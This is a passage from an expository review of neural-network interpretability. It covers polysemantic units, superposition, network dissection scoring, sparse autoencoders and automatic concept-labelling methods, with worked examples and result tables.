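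Researchers call a unit with several meanings polysemantic and a unit with a single meaning monosemantic. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a ResNet-50 unit, found by Dreyer and colleagues, that responds strongly to lipstick and to wild boars. In *DUNE*, Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026) show a unit that responds to dogs, violins and oceans in DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on images without labels. Mu and Andreas judged 31% of the units they inspected to be polysemantic.

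Whether a unit counts as polysemantic depends on the observer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internals of networks, says only that the concepts a polysemantic unit responds to appear unrelated from a human perspective. In an example from a reader's comment on the Alignment Forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, someone who knows little thermodynamics looks at a part of a network that tracks entropy. The part's activation rises both when a system gets warmer and when two gases mix, so the observer concludes that the part must be polysemantic.

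Something similar can happen with words. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy*, point out that a unit in a language model may be active for both lenders and riversides simply because it detects the word "bank". Standard measures would count this as two unrelated concepts in one unit. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* cites an argument by Nick Cammarata that many seemingly polysemantic units detect one coherent pattern. The test with cats and cars is evidence against such a pattern in one unit, but it covers only the shared properties that somebody thought of.

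### Five criteria for "monosemantic"

*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, distinguishes five criteria that researchers use to call a unit monosemantic:

- it is active on a coherent set of inputs
- it reliably detects a particular concept
- a short description in words captures its behaviour
- it plays a single causal role in the network's computation
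- nobody can split it into smaller components

A unit can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, a unit active only on side views of airplanes has coherent inputs, but it isn't a reliable airplane detector because it misses front views. In the language model GPT-2, short descriptions written by GPT-4 captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 of 307,000 units. The short descriptions did poorly, but this doesn't show how many causal roles each unit plays.

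The paper argues that only two criteria make a unit monosemantic. The unit must correspond to a single variable that matters causally in the network's computation, and splitting it further must not improve the explanation at the chosen level of detail. The other criteria either give inconclusive evidence of monosemanticity or describe properties that make a unit easier for people to understand.

Network dissection does not test a unit's causal role or whether the unit can be split, so a unit that matches no concept in the dictionary can still be monosemantic in the paper's sense. The rails unit is probably monosemantic if later layers use it as a single variable.

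### What several meanings do to the score

A unit with several meanings can fall below the 0.04 cut-off even if all of its active region lies on concepts in the dictionary. Let A be the area of the active region. Suppose that this region splits equally among *k* concepts that don't overlap, and that each concept covers an area of 10A. The overlap with one concept is A/*k*, and the active region and the concept together cover A + 10A − A/*k*. So

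IoU = (A/*k*) / (11A − A/*k*) = 1/(11*k* − 1)

| Number of concepts | IoU with each concept | IoU with all of them joined by OR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.048 | 0.050 |
| 3 | 0.031 | 0.033 |
| 4 | 0.023 | 0.025 |

With three concepts, the unit fails to match, even with the correct formula. The three concepts contain the whole active region but cover 30 times its area, so the formula scores 1/30.

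The size of the concepts matters as much as their number. If each concept covers *r* times the area of the active region, the unit's score on each is 1/((*r* + 1)*k* − 1). The example above has an active share of 0.5% and assumes that each concept covers 5% of the pixels, which is a lot for an object. If each concept covered only 0.5%, a unit with 12 meanings would still match, scoring 0.043 on each.

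The split can also be unequal. In the example, a concept that covers a share *s* of the active region scores *s*/(11 − *s*), which exceeds 0.04 once *s* is above 42%. The unit then gets that concept's label, and its other meanings go unrecorded.

A unit with three equal meanings would get a score that rounds to 0.03, as do the scores of 62 unmatched units in MIT CSAIL's AlexNet layer. A perfect detector for one concept that covers a sixth of the pixels would get the same rounded score, so the score alone does not show that a unit is polysemantic.

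### The toy model of superposition

One explanation for polysemantic units is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has units. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) uses a network small enough to show when this happens. The paper treats a feature as a property of the input that the layer represents by a direction, and it uses artificially generated features, so the true features are known.

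The input *x* is a list of *n* features. Each feature is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into a smaller number *m* of hidden values and then tries to reconstruct it:

*h* = W*x* and *x*′ = ReLU(Wᵀ*h* + *b*)

Each column of the matrix W is the direction of one feature, and *b* is a set of constants. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by the importance I of each feature:

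L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ)²

Representing another feature lowers the error on that feature, but disturbs the others if its direction isn't at right angles to theirs. Elhage and colleagues call this interference. Without the ReLU, interference adds at least as much error as representing the extra feature removes, so the network keeps only the *m* most important features. The ReLU removes negative interference whenever a single feature is active, and sparsity makes it rare for several to be active at once.

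Suppose a network has one hidden value for two equally important features, each active in 10% of inputs. If the network represents only the first feature, the best constant output for the second is its average, 0.05, and the loss is 0.031. Alternatively, the network can set *h* = *x*₁ − *x*₂ and read positive values as the first feature and negative values as the second. The reconstruction is then perfect unless both features are active, which happens in 1% of inputs. The average squared error in those inputs is 1/3, so the loss is 0.0033. If both features were always active, sharing the hidden value would be worse, with a loss of 0.33 against 0.083. Elhage and colleagues found that the solution switched abruptly between such alternatives as they varied sparsity and importance, both in theory and in trained networks.

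They also trained the network to store five features of varying importance in two hidden values. With dense features, it stored only the two most important, in directions at right angles. At 80% sparsity, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, in directions that form a pentagon. The table gives each unit's response to each feature at full strength, for directions of length 1 and with the first feature placed along the first unit.

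| Feature | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| 3 | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| 4 | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| 5 | 0.31 | −0.95 |

Both units respond to several features, but the network can still recover any feature that is active alone. If only feature 1 is active, its output receives 1, the outputs for features 2 and 5 receive 0.31, and those for features 3 and 4 receive −0.81. Adding a constant of about −0.31 cancels the small positive values, and the ReLU sets the negative ones to zero. The constant also lowers the output for feature 1 to 0.69, but the network can partly make up for this by lengthening the feature directions.

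The hidden values have no nonlinearity of their own, so their axes aren't privileged, and the network works equally well if the whole pentagon is rotated. In the orientation shown in the table, feature 1 causes the strongest activations of unit 1, so a method that looks only at the top activations would classify this unit as monosemantic. If the pentagon is rotated by 36 degrees, unit 1 responds to two features equally, with strength 0.81.

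When Elhage and colleagues also applied a ReLU to the hidden values, some units came to represent a single feature and others a mixture of several. They also showed that a network can compute with features in superposition, using absolute value as an example. In the basic model, less important features went into superposition before more important ones. If real networks behave similarly, mixed units should mostly carry rarer or less useful features.

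Suppose a layer with four units after a ReLU stores six concepts, one for each possible pair of units, and each concept activates both units in its pair to about 1. Each unit belongs to three pairs, so it responds to three concepts and scores 0.031 on each if the concepts are as large as in the earlier example. Dissection therefore leaves all four units unmatched. But the sum of units 1 and 2 is about 2 for their shared concept and at most about 1 for any other, so its most active region lies wholly inside that concept and scores 0.10. The same holds for the other pairs, so six directions match although no unit does. However, concepts can interfere when they appear together. If a pixel shows both the concept of units 1 and 3 and that of units 2 and 4, all four units are active, and all six concepts appear to be present.

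A layer with 256 dimensions has only 256 directions at right angles to one another, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Elhage and colleagues nevertheless say it is very unclear how far their results generalise to real networks. The Alignment Forum post adds that the toy model penalises even tiny positive interference, which real networks presumably learn to ignore.

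### Polysemanticity without superposition, and the reverse

Superposition is one hypothesis about why units are polysemantic, and the post gives three others. First, a layer may have fewer features than units but store them along directions that don't line up with individual units, as in the earlier example where a 45-degree rotation made one mixture respond to both lamps and beds. A rotation could then recover every feature, which is impossible in superposition. Second, the network may not represent its features as directions at all. Third, it may memorise its inputs in something like a binary code, in which no part has a meaning of its own.

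Training can also produce polysemantic units when a network has enough units to give each meaning its own. The post describes small networks trained to compute simple functions, such as the absolute value, for which solutions with one meaning per unit exist. Networks wide enough to reach zero error still settled on polysemantic solutions. This evidence is informal and comes from toy tasks. The post still attributes a substantial share of polysemanticity in real networks to superposition, and notes that it does not demonstrate other causes in a real network.

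Superposition does not necessarily make a given unit polysemantic. If a layer has more features than units, at least one unit must take part in several features, but others can be dedicated to one. Dissection can also miss superposition because it looks only at a unit's highest values. If a unit stores two features as opposite directions, it is positive for one and negative for the other, so its highest values correspond to only one of them. Superposition can even occur in a layer without privileged axes, such as a word embedding.

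There is some evidence that features share units in a real image network. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, another copy of the post, refers to a car feature in InceptionV1 that connects to many polysemantic units, including some that look like dog detectors. We would expect this if the network stored cars in units that mostly serve other purposes.

### Concepts spread over several units

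If superposition or rotation explains some unmatched units, combinations of units should match concepts better than single units. Fong and Vedaldi (*Net2Vec*, 2018) tested this on AlexNet with the 682 Broden concepts that have pixel labels. For each concept, they learned one weight per unit so that the weighted sum of the units' active regions predicted which pixels showed the concept. On new images, they then compared the IoU of this combination with that of the best single unit.

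The combination did at least as well as the single unit for 75.7% of the concepts in the last convolutional layer and 91.6% in the first, where it scored up to four times as high for some colours. Most concepts needed only some of a layer's units. In the last layer, the average score peaked at 8 units for materials and parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. The concepts for which combinations did worse had few training images or were very small objects, so poor fitting may explain those cases.

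Each unit also served several concepts. With 682 concepts and 256 units in the last layer, the average unit would be the best one for 2.7 concepts, but many units were never the best for any. These units can still contribute to many combinations, so Fong and Vedaldi's suggestion that they probably don't help to detect highly discriminative features is too strong. Their own data support this, because a unit's weight in the combination correlated significantly with its individual IoU for 82% of the concepts, so units with modest scores tended to receive modest weights rather than none.

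Some units that seem to represent several concepts actually represent one thing those concepts have in common. One AlexNet unit was active for sheep, horses and cows, and Fong and Vedaldi interpret it as a detector for the torsos of farm animals. They add that people may or may not be able to interpret the common factor behind a unit's concepts.

Using combinations of units improved results five- to sixfold in networks trained without human labels, compared with two- to fourfold in networks trained with them. Fong and Vedaldi conclude that networks trained without labels spread Broden's concepts over more units. This may be why only 19% of units matched a concept in the network trained to predict sounds.

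The experiment measured IoU only on images that contain the concept, so the scores leave out false alarms on other images and aren't comparable with the 0.04 cut-off. It also fitted the weights to human labels, so the result shows that the information is in the layer, but not that the network itself uses those combinations.

Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, looked for directions without using concept labels. They clustered a layer's activations with K-means and treated each cluster centre as a direction. Their interpretability index is the average similarity, measured with another image network, among the five images that most activate a direction. In an early layer of a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, the 256 cluster directions had a higher average index than the 256 units.

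They then split the units at the median index and repeated the clustering within each half. The 128 less interpretable units yielded directions as coherent as those from the other half. This is the most direct evidence here that units that are uninterpretable individually can together represent interpretable features.

However, clustering groups images with similar activations, so the top images of a cluster direction tend to look alike almost by construction. The index agreed reasonably well with human judgements only in early layers, and it covers only five images per direction. Klindt and colleagues also didn't score units against Broden, so the less interpretable half isn't the same as the unmatched units.

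### Splitting one unit into several

*PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) separates a unit's meanings without changing the network. It identifies the units in earlier layers that cause each activation. If dogs and violins activate the same unit through different earlier units, the method treats it as two "virtual" units, one for each route.

Bağcı and colleagues turn these virtual units into real ones. For each strong activation of a unit, their method, DUNE, multiplies each incoming weight by the value that arrives through it. This list of products shows which earlier units caused the activation. A clustering algorithm groups similar lists and determines the number of groups. DUNE then replaces the unit with one subunit per group and divides the original weights among them.

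Suppose a unit has weights of 2 from a fur detector, 3 from a string detector and 1 from a detector for brown. The dog subunit gets the weights 2, 0 and 0.5, and the violin subunit gets 0, 3 and 0.5. For a dog, the three detectors output 4, 0 and 2, so the original unit computes 8 + 0 + 2 = 10. The dog subunit computes 9 and the violin subunit 1, which add up to 10. The subunits' values add up to the original unit's value for every input because their weights add up to the original weights, so the rest of the network behaves as before.

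In DINOv2, the method split one unit into two subunits and another into four, which the researchers labeled by hand. It could also help identify units that only appear polysemantic. A unit for vertical rails should receive its input from the same edge detectors whether the rails belong to a cradle or a bus, so its activations should form one group. But if the previous layer already mixes dogs and violins in the same units, the method can't separate them. The subunits may also reflect different views of one object instead of different concepts.

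Lee, Kwon and colleagues, in *SPICE*, criticise earlier work for fixing the number of groups in advance, a weakness of many such methods. This weakness also affects the polysemanticity index of Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*. They take the 50 image patches that most activate a unit, represent them with CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, and sort them into two to five clusters. The index multiplies three scores, which measure how well the clusters separate, how well they agree with image classes, and how clearly each one matches a phrase. Each score is first compared with a random baseline.

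In a ResNet-50, units in the last block scored higher for polysemanticity than those in the block before. For one high-scoring unit, the patches split 54 to 46 between column-like vertical structures and foliage. A lower-scoring unit responded consistently to dog faces. For ten high-scoring units, Gupta and Kumar also replaced the most active patch in an image with another patch. Activation rose on average when the new patch came from the same cluster and fell when it came from the unit's other cluster.

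The index is less convincing than these examples. Its baseline for cluster separation uses rotated copies of the patches' representations. Rotation preserves distances, and the separation score depends only on distances, so each unit's baseline score should equal its real score. The near-perfect distinction between real units and this baseline is therefore hard to explain. The score for matching phrases correlated only weakly, at 0.21, between two versions of the text model. The index also rewards clusters that match classes and phrases, so a unit that mixes several unfamiliar patterns would score low.

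### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders try to recover all of a layer's features at once. The idea follows from superposition. If a layer stores many features along overlapping directions, and only a few are active at a time, then it should often be possible to work out which ones are active. The autoencoder takes the layer's activations *x*, computes a much longer list *a* of feature activations, and reconstructs *x* from it:

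*a* = ReLU(W₁*x* + *b*₁) and *x̂* = W₂*a* + *b*₂

Training minimises ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ*a*ᵢ. The second term penalises active features, so most *a*ᵢ are zero. A common variant drops the penalty and keeps only the *k* largest activations. Each column of W₂ is the direction of one learned feature, and researchers describe the feature by looking at the inputs that activate it.

Sparse autoencoders also work on image networks. In the early layers of InceptionV1, they split some polysemantic units into more monosemantic features and revealed curve detectors missing from the set known from single units. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to CLIP and introduced a measure of how monosemantic each feature is.

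Bağcı and colleagues compared several kinds of sparse autoencoder and DUNE on the last layer of a DINOv2 network, using eight times as many features as units. The table gives the share of the activations' variance that each method reproduces, the network's ImageNet accuracy when it uses the reconstruction, and a score for how well a single concept predicts each feature's activation over all the images.

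| Method | Variance reproduced | Accuracy | Prediction from one concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original units | 100% | 84.3% | 10.5 |
| Basic sparse autoencoder | 47.8% | 77.6% | 10.8 |
| JumpReLU | 99.97% | 84.3% | 8.1 |
| BatchTopK | 89.2% | 82.1% | 30.0 |
| Archetypal | 84.8% | 81.3% | 33.0 |
| Matching Pursuit | 90.3% | 82.9% | 31.8 |
| DUNE | 100% | 84.3% | 34.1 |

Features from the best autoencoders were about three times as predictable from a single concept as the original units were, which supports the view that much of the difficulty lies in the choice of units. But these autoencoders left 10 to 15% of the variance unexplained, and removing that variance lowered the network's accuracy by one to three points. JumpReLU autoencoders reproduced nearly all the variance, but their features were less predictable than the original units. Since a unit's activity may lie partly in the missing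 variance, an autoencoder with readable features may still fail to explain a particular unmatched unit.

In *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026) describe a general tension in which autoencoders that reconstruct accurately with few active features often fail to learn monosemantic ones. In *MonoLoss*, Nasiri-Sarvi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) give a related explanation, that the usual training objective only weakly encourages features with a single meaning, and propose adding a term that rewards such features directly.

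Many learned features are also hard to describe. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* searches autoencoders for a language model for features that detect words by their first letter. The chosen feature agreed closely with the letter in only 5% of the combinations of autoencoder and letter. The feature for "b" also covered "getBean" and "listBox", as if it detected a "b" near the start. A rule for this feature scored 0.93 out of 1 on held-out examples but only 0.55 on the whole vocabulary, so a description can look accurate because the test examples are too similar to one another.

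Concepts can also remain spread over several features. In the same paper's tests on photographs, the best single feature identified the tench, a fish, with a score of 0.45, while five features together scored 0.77. With the ReLU autoencoder, 13 of 15 image and text concepts needed several features for the best result. A variant that keeps only the largest activations did better with one feature, and gave the best overall result for 12 of the 15. How spread out a concept seems therefore depends partly on the autoencoder.

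Better tests of descriptions are becoming available. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), one model writes a description and another uses it to rank unseen examples by activation. The paper counts only the improvement over an uninformative guess, and reports feature polysemanticity and redundancy that earlier evaluations missed. Stability across runs may also help identify good features. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) found that more stable features were also more monosemantic, with a rank correlation of 0.71 over 40 combinations of data, model and autoencoder. It notes, however, that a well-defined feature may still encode a distinction that matches no human category.

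Readable features don't prove that a network has learned anything. When researchers trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights, the usual summary scores were often similar to those for trained models. This may be because the input data already contain many sparse features, which a random network largely preserves. So if an autoencoder splits an unmatched unit into readable parts, researchers should repeat the procedure on the same network with random weights. If similar parts appear, they probably come from the images and not from what the unit learned.

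## Concepts that the dictionary leaves out

Some units may match no concept only because the dictionary is incomplete. Interpreting them may not require sparse autoencoders, which look for features without a predefined list of concepts. Zhou and colleagues warned that a unit that detects something people understand well will score poorly if Broden has no labelled examples of it, and they promised a larger vocabulary in later versions.

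### Units that people could describe

The journal version of network dissection compares the automatic labels with descriptions by people, for all five convolutional layers of an AlexNet trained on scenes. For each unit, three people looked at the image patches that activated it most, and each wrote a short phrase and rated their confidence in it. Zhou and colleagues kept the most common phrase, or the most confident one if all three differed, and asked other raters whether it was valid. For units with a valid phrase, raters then saw fifteen images with the active patches highlighted and voted on whether a phrase described most of them. The raters didn't know whether the phrase came from a person or from network dissection.

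| Layer | Units with an accepted human description | Yes votes for the human descriptions | Yes votes for the automatic labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 (59%) | 82% | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 (49%) | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 (64%) | 83% | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 (67%) | 82% | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 (76%) | 91% | 71% |

People could describe 194 units in the last layer, but in a layer of the same design, only 99 units match a concept in MIT CSAIL's list. If the two layers are comparable, at least 95 of the 157 unmatched units have a description that people accept.

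That is an upper limit on what missing annotations can explain, partly because the raters saw only the top images. Some accepted descriptions may also already be in Broden. People described 114 of the 194 units as objects and 21 as scenes, and Broden lists hundreds of each, so some of these units probably failed because of the scoring rule. Separating the two causes would require looking up each accepted phrase in the dictionary.

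### Why the first layer fares worst

In the first layer, the share of yes votes was 45 percentage points lower for the automatic labels than for the human descriptions, compared with 20 to 29 points lower in the other layers. People described 36 of the 57 first-layer units as colours, 19 as textures and 2 as objects. The automatic labels received 44% of the votes on the colour units and 26% on the texture units.

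A unit in an early layer responds to a very small patch of the image, which may contain only an edge or a few parallel lines. Broden has 47 texture labels, such as "chequered", but none specifies a direction, and each applies to a whole photograph. People also had trouble describing early texture units. Their descriptions received 68% of the votes in the first layer, compared with 96% in the last. Zhou and colleagues conclude that people can easily identify high-level detectors but find low-level ones, especially textures, harder to put into words.

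One unit in the fourth layer received the label "crosswalk" from network dissection, but people called it "horizontal lines". Broden has no entry for horizontal lines, so the search returned a listed object that has them, much as it did for the unit that seems to detect vertical rails. A concept missing from the dictionary can therefore lead to a wrong label as well as to no label. For another unit in the same layer, people named an object, windows, while network dissection named a pattern, "chequered". If the unit's top images all show windows with a chequered pattern, they can't settle which label is right. Settling it would take pictures of chequered tablecloths and of plain windows.

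### Features that took experiments to name

Some visual features have a name only because researchers spent months studying a few units. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and Carter (2020) studied ten units in an early layer of InceptionV1. Each responds most to curves at one orientation and gradually less as the curve rotates away from it, and together the ten cover all orientations. Many of the images that most activate one of these units show clocks, so a method that relied on the top images and had "clock" but not "curve" in its dictionary could easily label it a clock detector.

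Cammarata and colleagues checked whether the units respond to something that merely accompanies curves, or have a second function. They generated images from random noise by changing the pixels until a unit's activation was as high as possible. These images always showed curves, even when the procedure rewarded variety. Cammarata then sorted more than 800 photographs by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing the wrong way and unrelated images. Images of curves produced the strongest activations. Weak activations were far more common, and many came from images he had sorted as unrelated. When images were weighted by how strongly they activated the unit, curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of the total. When the researchers traced which earlier units had caused the activation, they found that many of the "unrelated" images contained faint curves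 he had missed.

In the last test, simple drawn curves of any colour activated the units by up to 24 standard deviations above the average for photographs, and drawn angles activated them more strongly the more the corner was rounded. One weakness was that barely visible changes in orientation or curvature could change the response by several standard deviations. *Curve Circuits* (2021) reports that artificial curve units with weights written by hand respond to drawn curves in roughly the same way as the trained units. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) also uses drawn curves to test features from sparse autoencoders.

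This is much better evidence than an IoU, but these units might still have no match if "curve" were added to Broden. Each unit prefers one orientation, so most of the curves in the photographs would lie outside its active region. The unit that Cammarata and colleagues studied most closely is active in 11% of cases, and the top 0.5% is only about a twentieth of those. A useful entry would need to be something like "curve that bulges to the upper left", with the pixels marked, and nobody builds image collections with labels that specific.

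High-low frequency detectors are less intuitive. Schubert, Voss and colleagues (2021), in *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, found fifteen of them in the layer just before the curve units. They respond where fine detail on one side meets a smooth area on the other, such as a hummingbird's sharp feathers against a blurred background. They also respond to watermark text, so they do not only detect object boundaries. Photographers call the quality of the blurred area "bokeh", but the transition has no common name.

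Schubert and colleagues used generated images, photographs and artificial patterns, as in the curve study, and then examined the detectors' weights. The strongest input connections came from two groups of earlier units, one for fine patterns and one for coarse ones. Each detector adds the first group and subtracts the second on one side of its patch, and does the reverse on the other side. Of the 20 units in the next layer with the strongest connections to these detectors, eight help detect boundaries. Similar units exist in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a ResNet, all between 29% and 33% of the way through the network. An AlexNet trained on Places also has some candidates.

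Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, found neurons in mice that closely resemble high-low frequency detectors. They recorded neurons while mice viewed 5,100 photographs, and trained a network to predict the responses. For each neuron, they then generated 20 images that differed from one another as much as possible but should each produce at least 85% of the neuron's strongest response. In live mice, the images produced about 75% of it. Many neurons responded strongly when one part of their field of view contained any piece of a fine texture and the other contained one fixed, coarser pattern. Ding and colleagues suggest that these neurons and the detectors may both serve to find boundaries. Given this similarity, such units are unlikely to be an accident of one network's training, even though Broden has no label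 for them.

The mouse study suggests that the image set, as well as the dictionary, may be incomplete. The team searched 41 million pieces of photographs for ones that should activate a neuron as strongly as the generated images. Only 0.006% qualified, and only 37% of the neurons had more than 20 such pieces. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026), which describes monkey neurons in words, warns that tests with hundreds or thousands of images may underestimate how many neurons have a clear meaning, because neurons that seemed uninterpretable can prove selective once the images are more varied.

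Few units have been studied closely. *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1* sorts the early units into families such as curves and boundaries, which its authors compare to network dissection. They suspect that some families are real, but call many others categories of convenience. They looked at many units for only a few minutes, so the names in such a catalogue are often first guesses.

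### Labels without a fixed list

Open-vocabulary methods try to do this naming automatically. MILAN (2022) trained a small network on descriptions written by people, so that it could write a phrase for the images that activate a unit most. CLIP-Dissect (2023) kept a word list but removed the need for annotations. It relies on CLIP, which converts pictures and texts into vectors that point in similar directions if the text fits the picture. The program multiplies the vector of every test image by the vector of every word, which gives a score for how well each word fits each image. It then takes the set *B* of images that most activate the unit and chooses the word *c* with the highest value of

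log E[*p*(*c* | *B*)] − λ log *p*(*c*)

The first term is large if the word fits the images in *B*. The second term subtracts a penalty, with strength λ, for words that fit images in general, such as "photo". Nobody has to mark any pixels, so the list of words can be any length.

Oikarinen and colleagues compared methods of both kinds on a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. For each label, they computed the correlation between the unit's activations and estimates of whether the label fits each image, which came from SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP. The table covers labels that consist of a single description.

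| Method | Source of the labels | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network dissection | fixed list | 0.124 | 0.034 |
| MILAN | free text | 0.092 | 0.019 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | free text from a language model | 0.153 | 0.105 |
| MAIA | free text from a language model with tools | 0.140 | 0.150 |
| INVERT | names of image classes and their groups | 0.187 | 0.134 |
| CLIP-Dissect | word list | 0.190 | 0.185 |
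| Linear Explanations | fixed list | 0.241 | 0.297 |

Methods based on Broden did poorly, and Oikarinen and colleagues think this is probably because Broden lacks the animal species that late units of an ImageNet network detect. The result supports the idea that missing annotations leave units unmatched, but the methods also differ in their images and scoring rules. For example, network dissection is designed to use a map of activations, but the transformer units tested have only one value per image. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that network dissection might do better on early layers or on networks trained on Places.

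A freer vocabulary did not guarantee better labels. Linear Explanations, the best method, chooses from a fixed list, and INVERT, whose vocabulary was little more than the class names, did as well as CLIP-Dissect on ResNet-50. SigLIP also supplied the training signal for Linear Explanations, which could have given it an advantage, but the ranking held up with human raters, whose ratings gave it an average correlation of 0.195, compared with 0.160 for CLIP-Dissect and about 0.12 for the other three methods tested. Oikarinen and colleagues attribute its lead to training on the unit's whole range of activations, whereas language models describe the top images too narrowly and sometimes miss the concept altogether. Even a correlation of 0.2 accounts for only about 4% of the variation in a unit's activation, so much of what the units do remains undescribed.

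*LINE* replaces the single guess with a loop. It starts from the 1,000 ImageNet class names, keeps the five that activate the unit most and adds five at random. A language model uses these names and their scores to propose a new concept. An image generator draws five pictures of it, and the concept's score is the unit's average activation on them. After ten rounds, the language model proposes one more concept that summarises the three best, and the program returns the highest-scoring concept. For one unit, the starting list gave "pool table" and "dumbbell", and the loop produced "weightlifting", which scored higher than the summary, "table-based exercise".

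LINE reportedly found concepts missing from the predefined vocabulary for 25% of units on average, and for up to 44%, meaning that a concept proposed by the language model beat the names on the starting list. That list was ImageNet's classes rather than Broden, and some of these units may already have had a match. The improvement may also be small, as when "hen" replaces "chicken", and with only five pictures per concept, some of the winners among 21 candidates will have won by luck. Tests on real photographs give better evidence. There, the average correlation with the units' activations was about twice as high for LINE's labels as for those of CLIP-Dissect and INVERT, though Describe-and-Dissect did better than LINE on both networks trained on Places.

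Such a search can still fail. For one unit that appears to respond to graduation attire, none of the ImageNet names on the starting list was related, and the search never found the right concept. The search also fails for abstract concepts that the image generator cannot draw, and the researchers expect similar trouble with medical and satellite images. An open vocabulary is therefore still limited to concepts that a language model can name and an image generator can depict.

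Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *AnyBottle*, name concepts last instead of first. A sparse autoencoder finds patterns in a layer, and a selection step keeps the few dozen that a task needs, so a pattern can be useful before it has a name. The researchers argue that concept collections built from web data rarely cover a specialised field, and that a single comparison with CLIP tends to miss a concept's boundaries. They prefer to test a proposed name on edited images, for example to see whether a pattern responds to colour or shape, and still want a person to check the result.

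### Deciding that a unit has no label

CLIP-Dissect and LINE give every unit the best label they have, even if the unit is noise, so researchers need a cut-off score to leave a unit unlabelled. CLIP-Dissect suggested a fixed cut-off of 0.16, after a user study in which 55 to 80% of the descriptions fitted and about 20 to 30% of the units had no simple label.

Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025), in *From Colors to Classes*, applied the method to four vision transformers with twelve layers of 768 units each, using the 20,000 most common English words. They pointed out that scores depend on the words and images, so a fixed cut-off doesn't carry over from one study to another. They kept only the units that scored above their layer's average. On average, 309 to 331 of the 768 units in a layer received a label, and the cut-offs were between 0.17 and 0.21.

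Setting the cutoff relative to the average score makes layers and networks easy to compare, but it largely fixes how many units are unmatched. If a better word list raised every unit's score by 0.05, the average would also rise by 0.05, and the same units would stay unlabelled. The figure of roughly 58% without a label therefore results from the rule and isn't evidence that the dictionary lacks words.

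Of the 20,000 words, only 1,450 appeared as labels above the cut-off. They include "elephant" and "violin", but also "itinerary", "habit", "slashdot" and "aaa". Dorszewski and colleagues classed 204 of the 1,450 as abstract, names or unknown. Some of these may be apt, since a unit could respond to the watermark of a camera brand such as "fujifilm", but "aaa" has no obvious visual meaning. A long list adds words like these along with the missing concepts.

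Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, use a cut-off with a clearer meaning, leaving a unit unlabelled if it resembles no listed concept more than it resembles an empty text. They represent each unit by the average vector, in a model like CLIP, of the image patches that activate it most, and compare this with the vectors of the concepts and the empty text. In a ResNet-50 that recognises oxen, several units important for that class had no label. By looking at the images, they identified three of these units as detectors of palm trees, watermarks and Indian people, all of which often appear in the ox photographs.

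These three are the clearest cases of missing annotation, because people recognised the concept at once after the method had failed. For example, nobody had listed palm trees as a feature of oxen. But these are selected examples, and Dreyer and colleagues also trace low scores in a VGG-16 to units that are very abstract or respond to several concepts. A longer list of concepts would not obviously help with those units.

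### What would count against the reading

No finite dictionary contains every concept, so a researcher can explain any unmatched unit by saying that its concept is missing, and can repeat this explanation if a larger dictionary doesn't match it either. The explanation is testable only if the researcher predicts in advance how fast the number of unmatched units should fall as the dictionary grows.

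Some of the drop in unmatched units with a larger dictionary will happen by chance. Suppose a unit with no preference has a 1 in 20,000 chance of passing the cut-off on any one word. If the words are independent, it gets a label about 6% of the time with Broden's 1,197 concepts and 63% of the time with 20,000 words. To measure the chance matches, researchers could pair each unit's activations with the wrong images, run the same list again and subtract the matches they get. They should also choose the labels on one set of images and test them on another.

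In MIT CSAIL's list for AlexNet, only 61 of Broden's 1,197 concepts, or 5%, label a matched unit, and they account for all 99 matches. As a rough prediction, if new concepts are of the same kind as the old ones, the number of matches can grow at most in proportion to the size of the dictionary, because some new concepts will fit units that already have a label. Doubling the dictionary should then add no more than 99 matches and leave at least 58 of the 157 unmatched units without one. Reaching 194 matches, the number of units that people could describe, would take at least 1,150 more concepts.

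A dictionary suited to the network's task should match more units. If missing species explain the poor results on ImageNet networks, adding a few hundred species should match many more units in those networks but few more in a network trained on scenes. If the gains were about the same in both, they would look like chance. If 120 of the 157 unmatched units in the AlexNet layer stayed unmatched however many concepts researchers added, missing annotations would explain the other 37 failures but not those 120.

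LINE comes closest to such a curve. When the search ran for 20 rounds instead of 10, the best score rose quickly for five or six rounds, steadily until about the fifteenth, and little after that. However, the curve tracks the best score so far, which can never fall, and it has no chance baseline. The flattening shows that the search stopped finding improvements, but this could be because it had found the right word or because the language model had run out of new suggestions.

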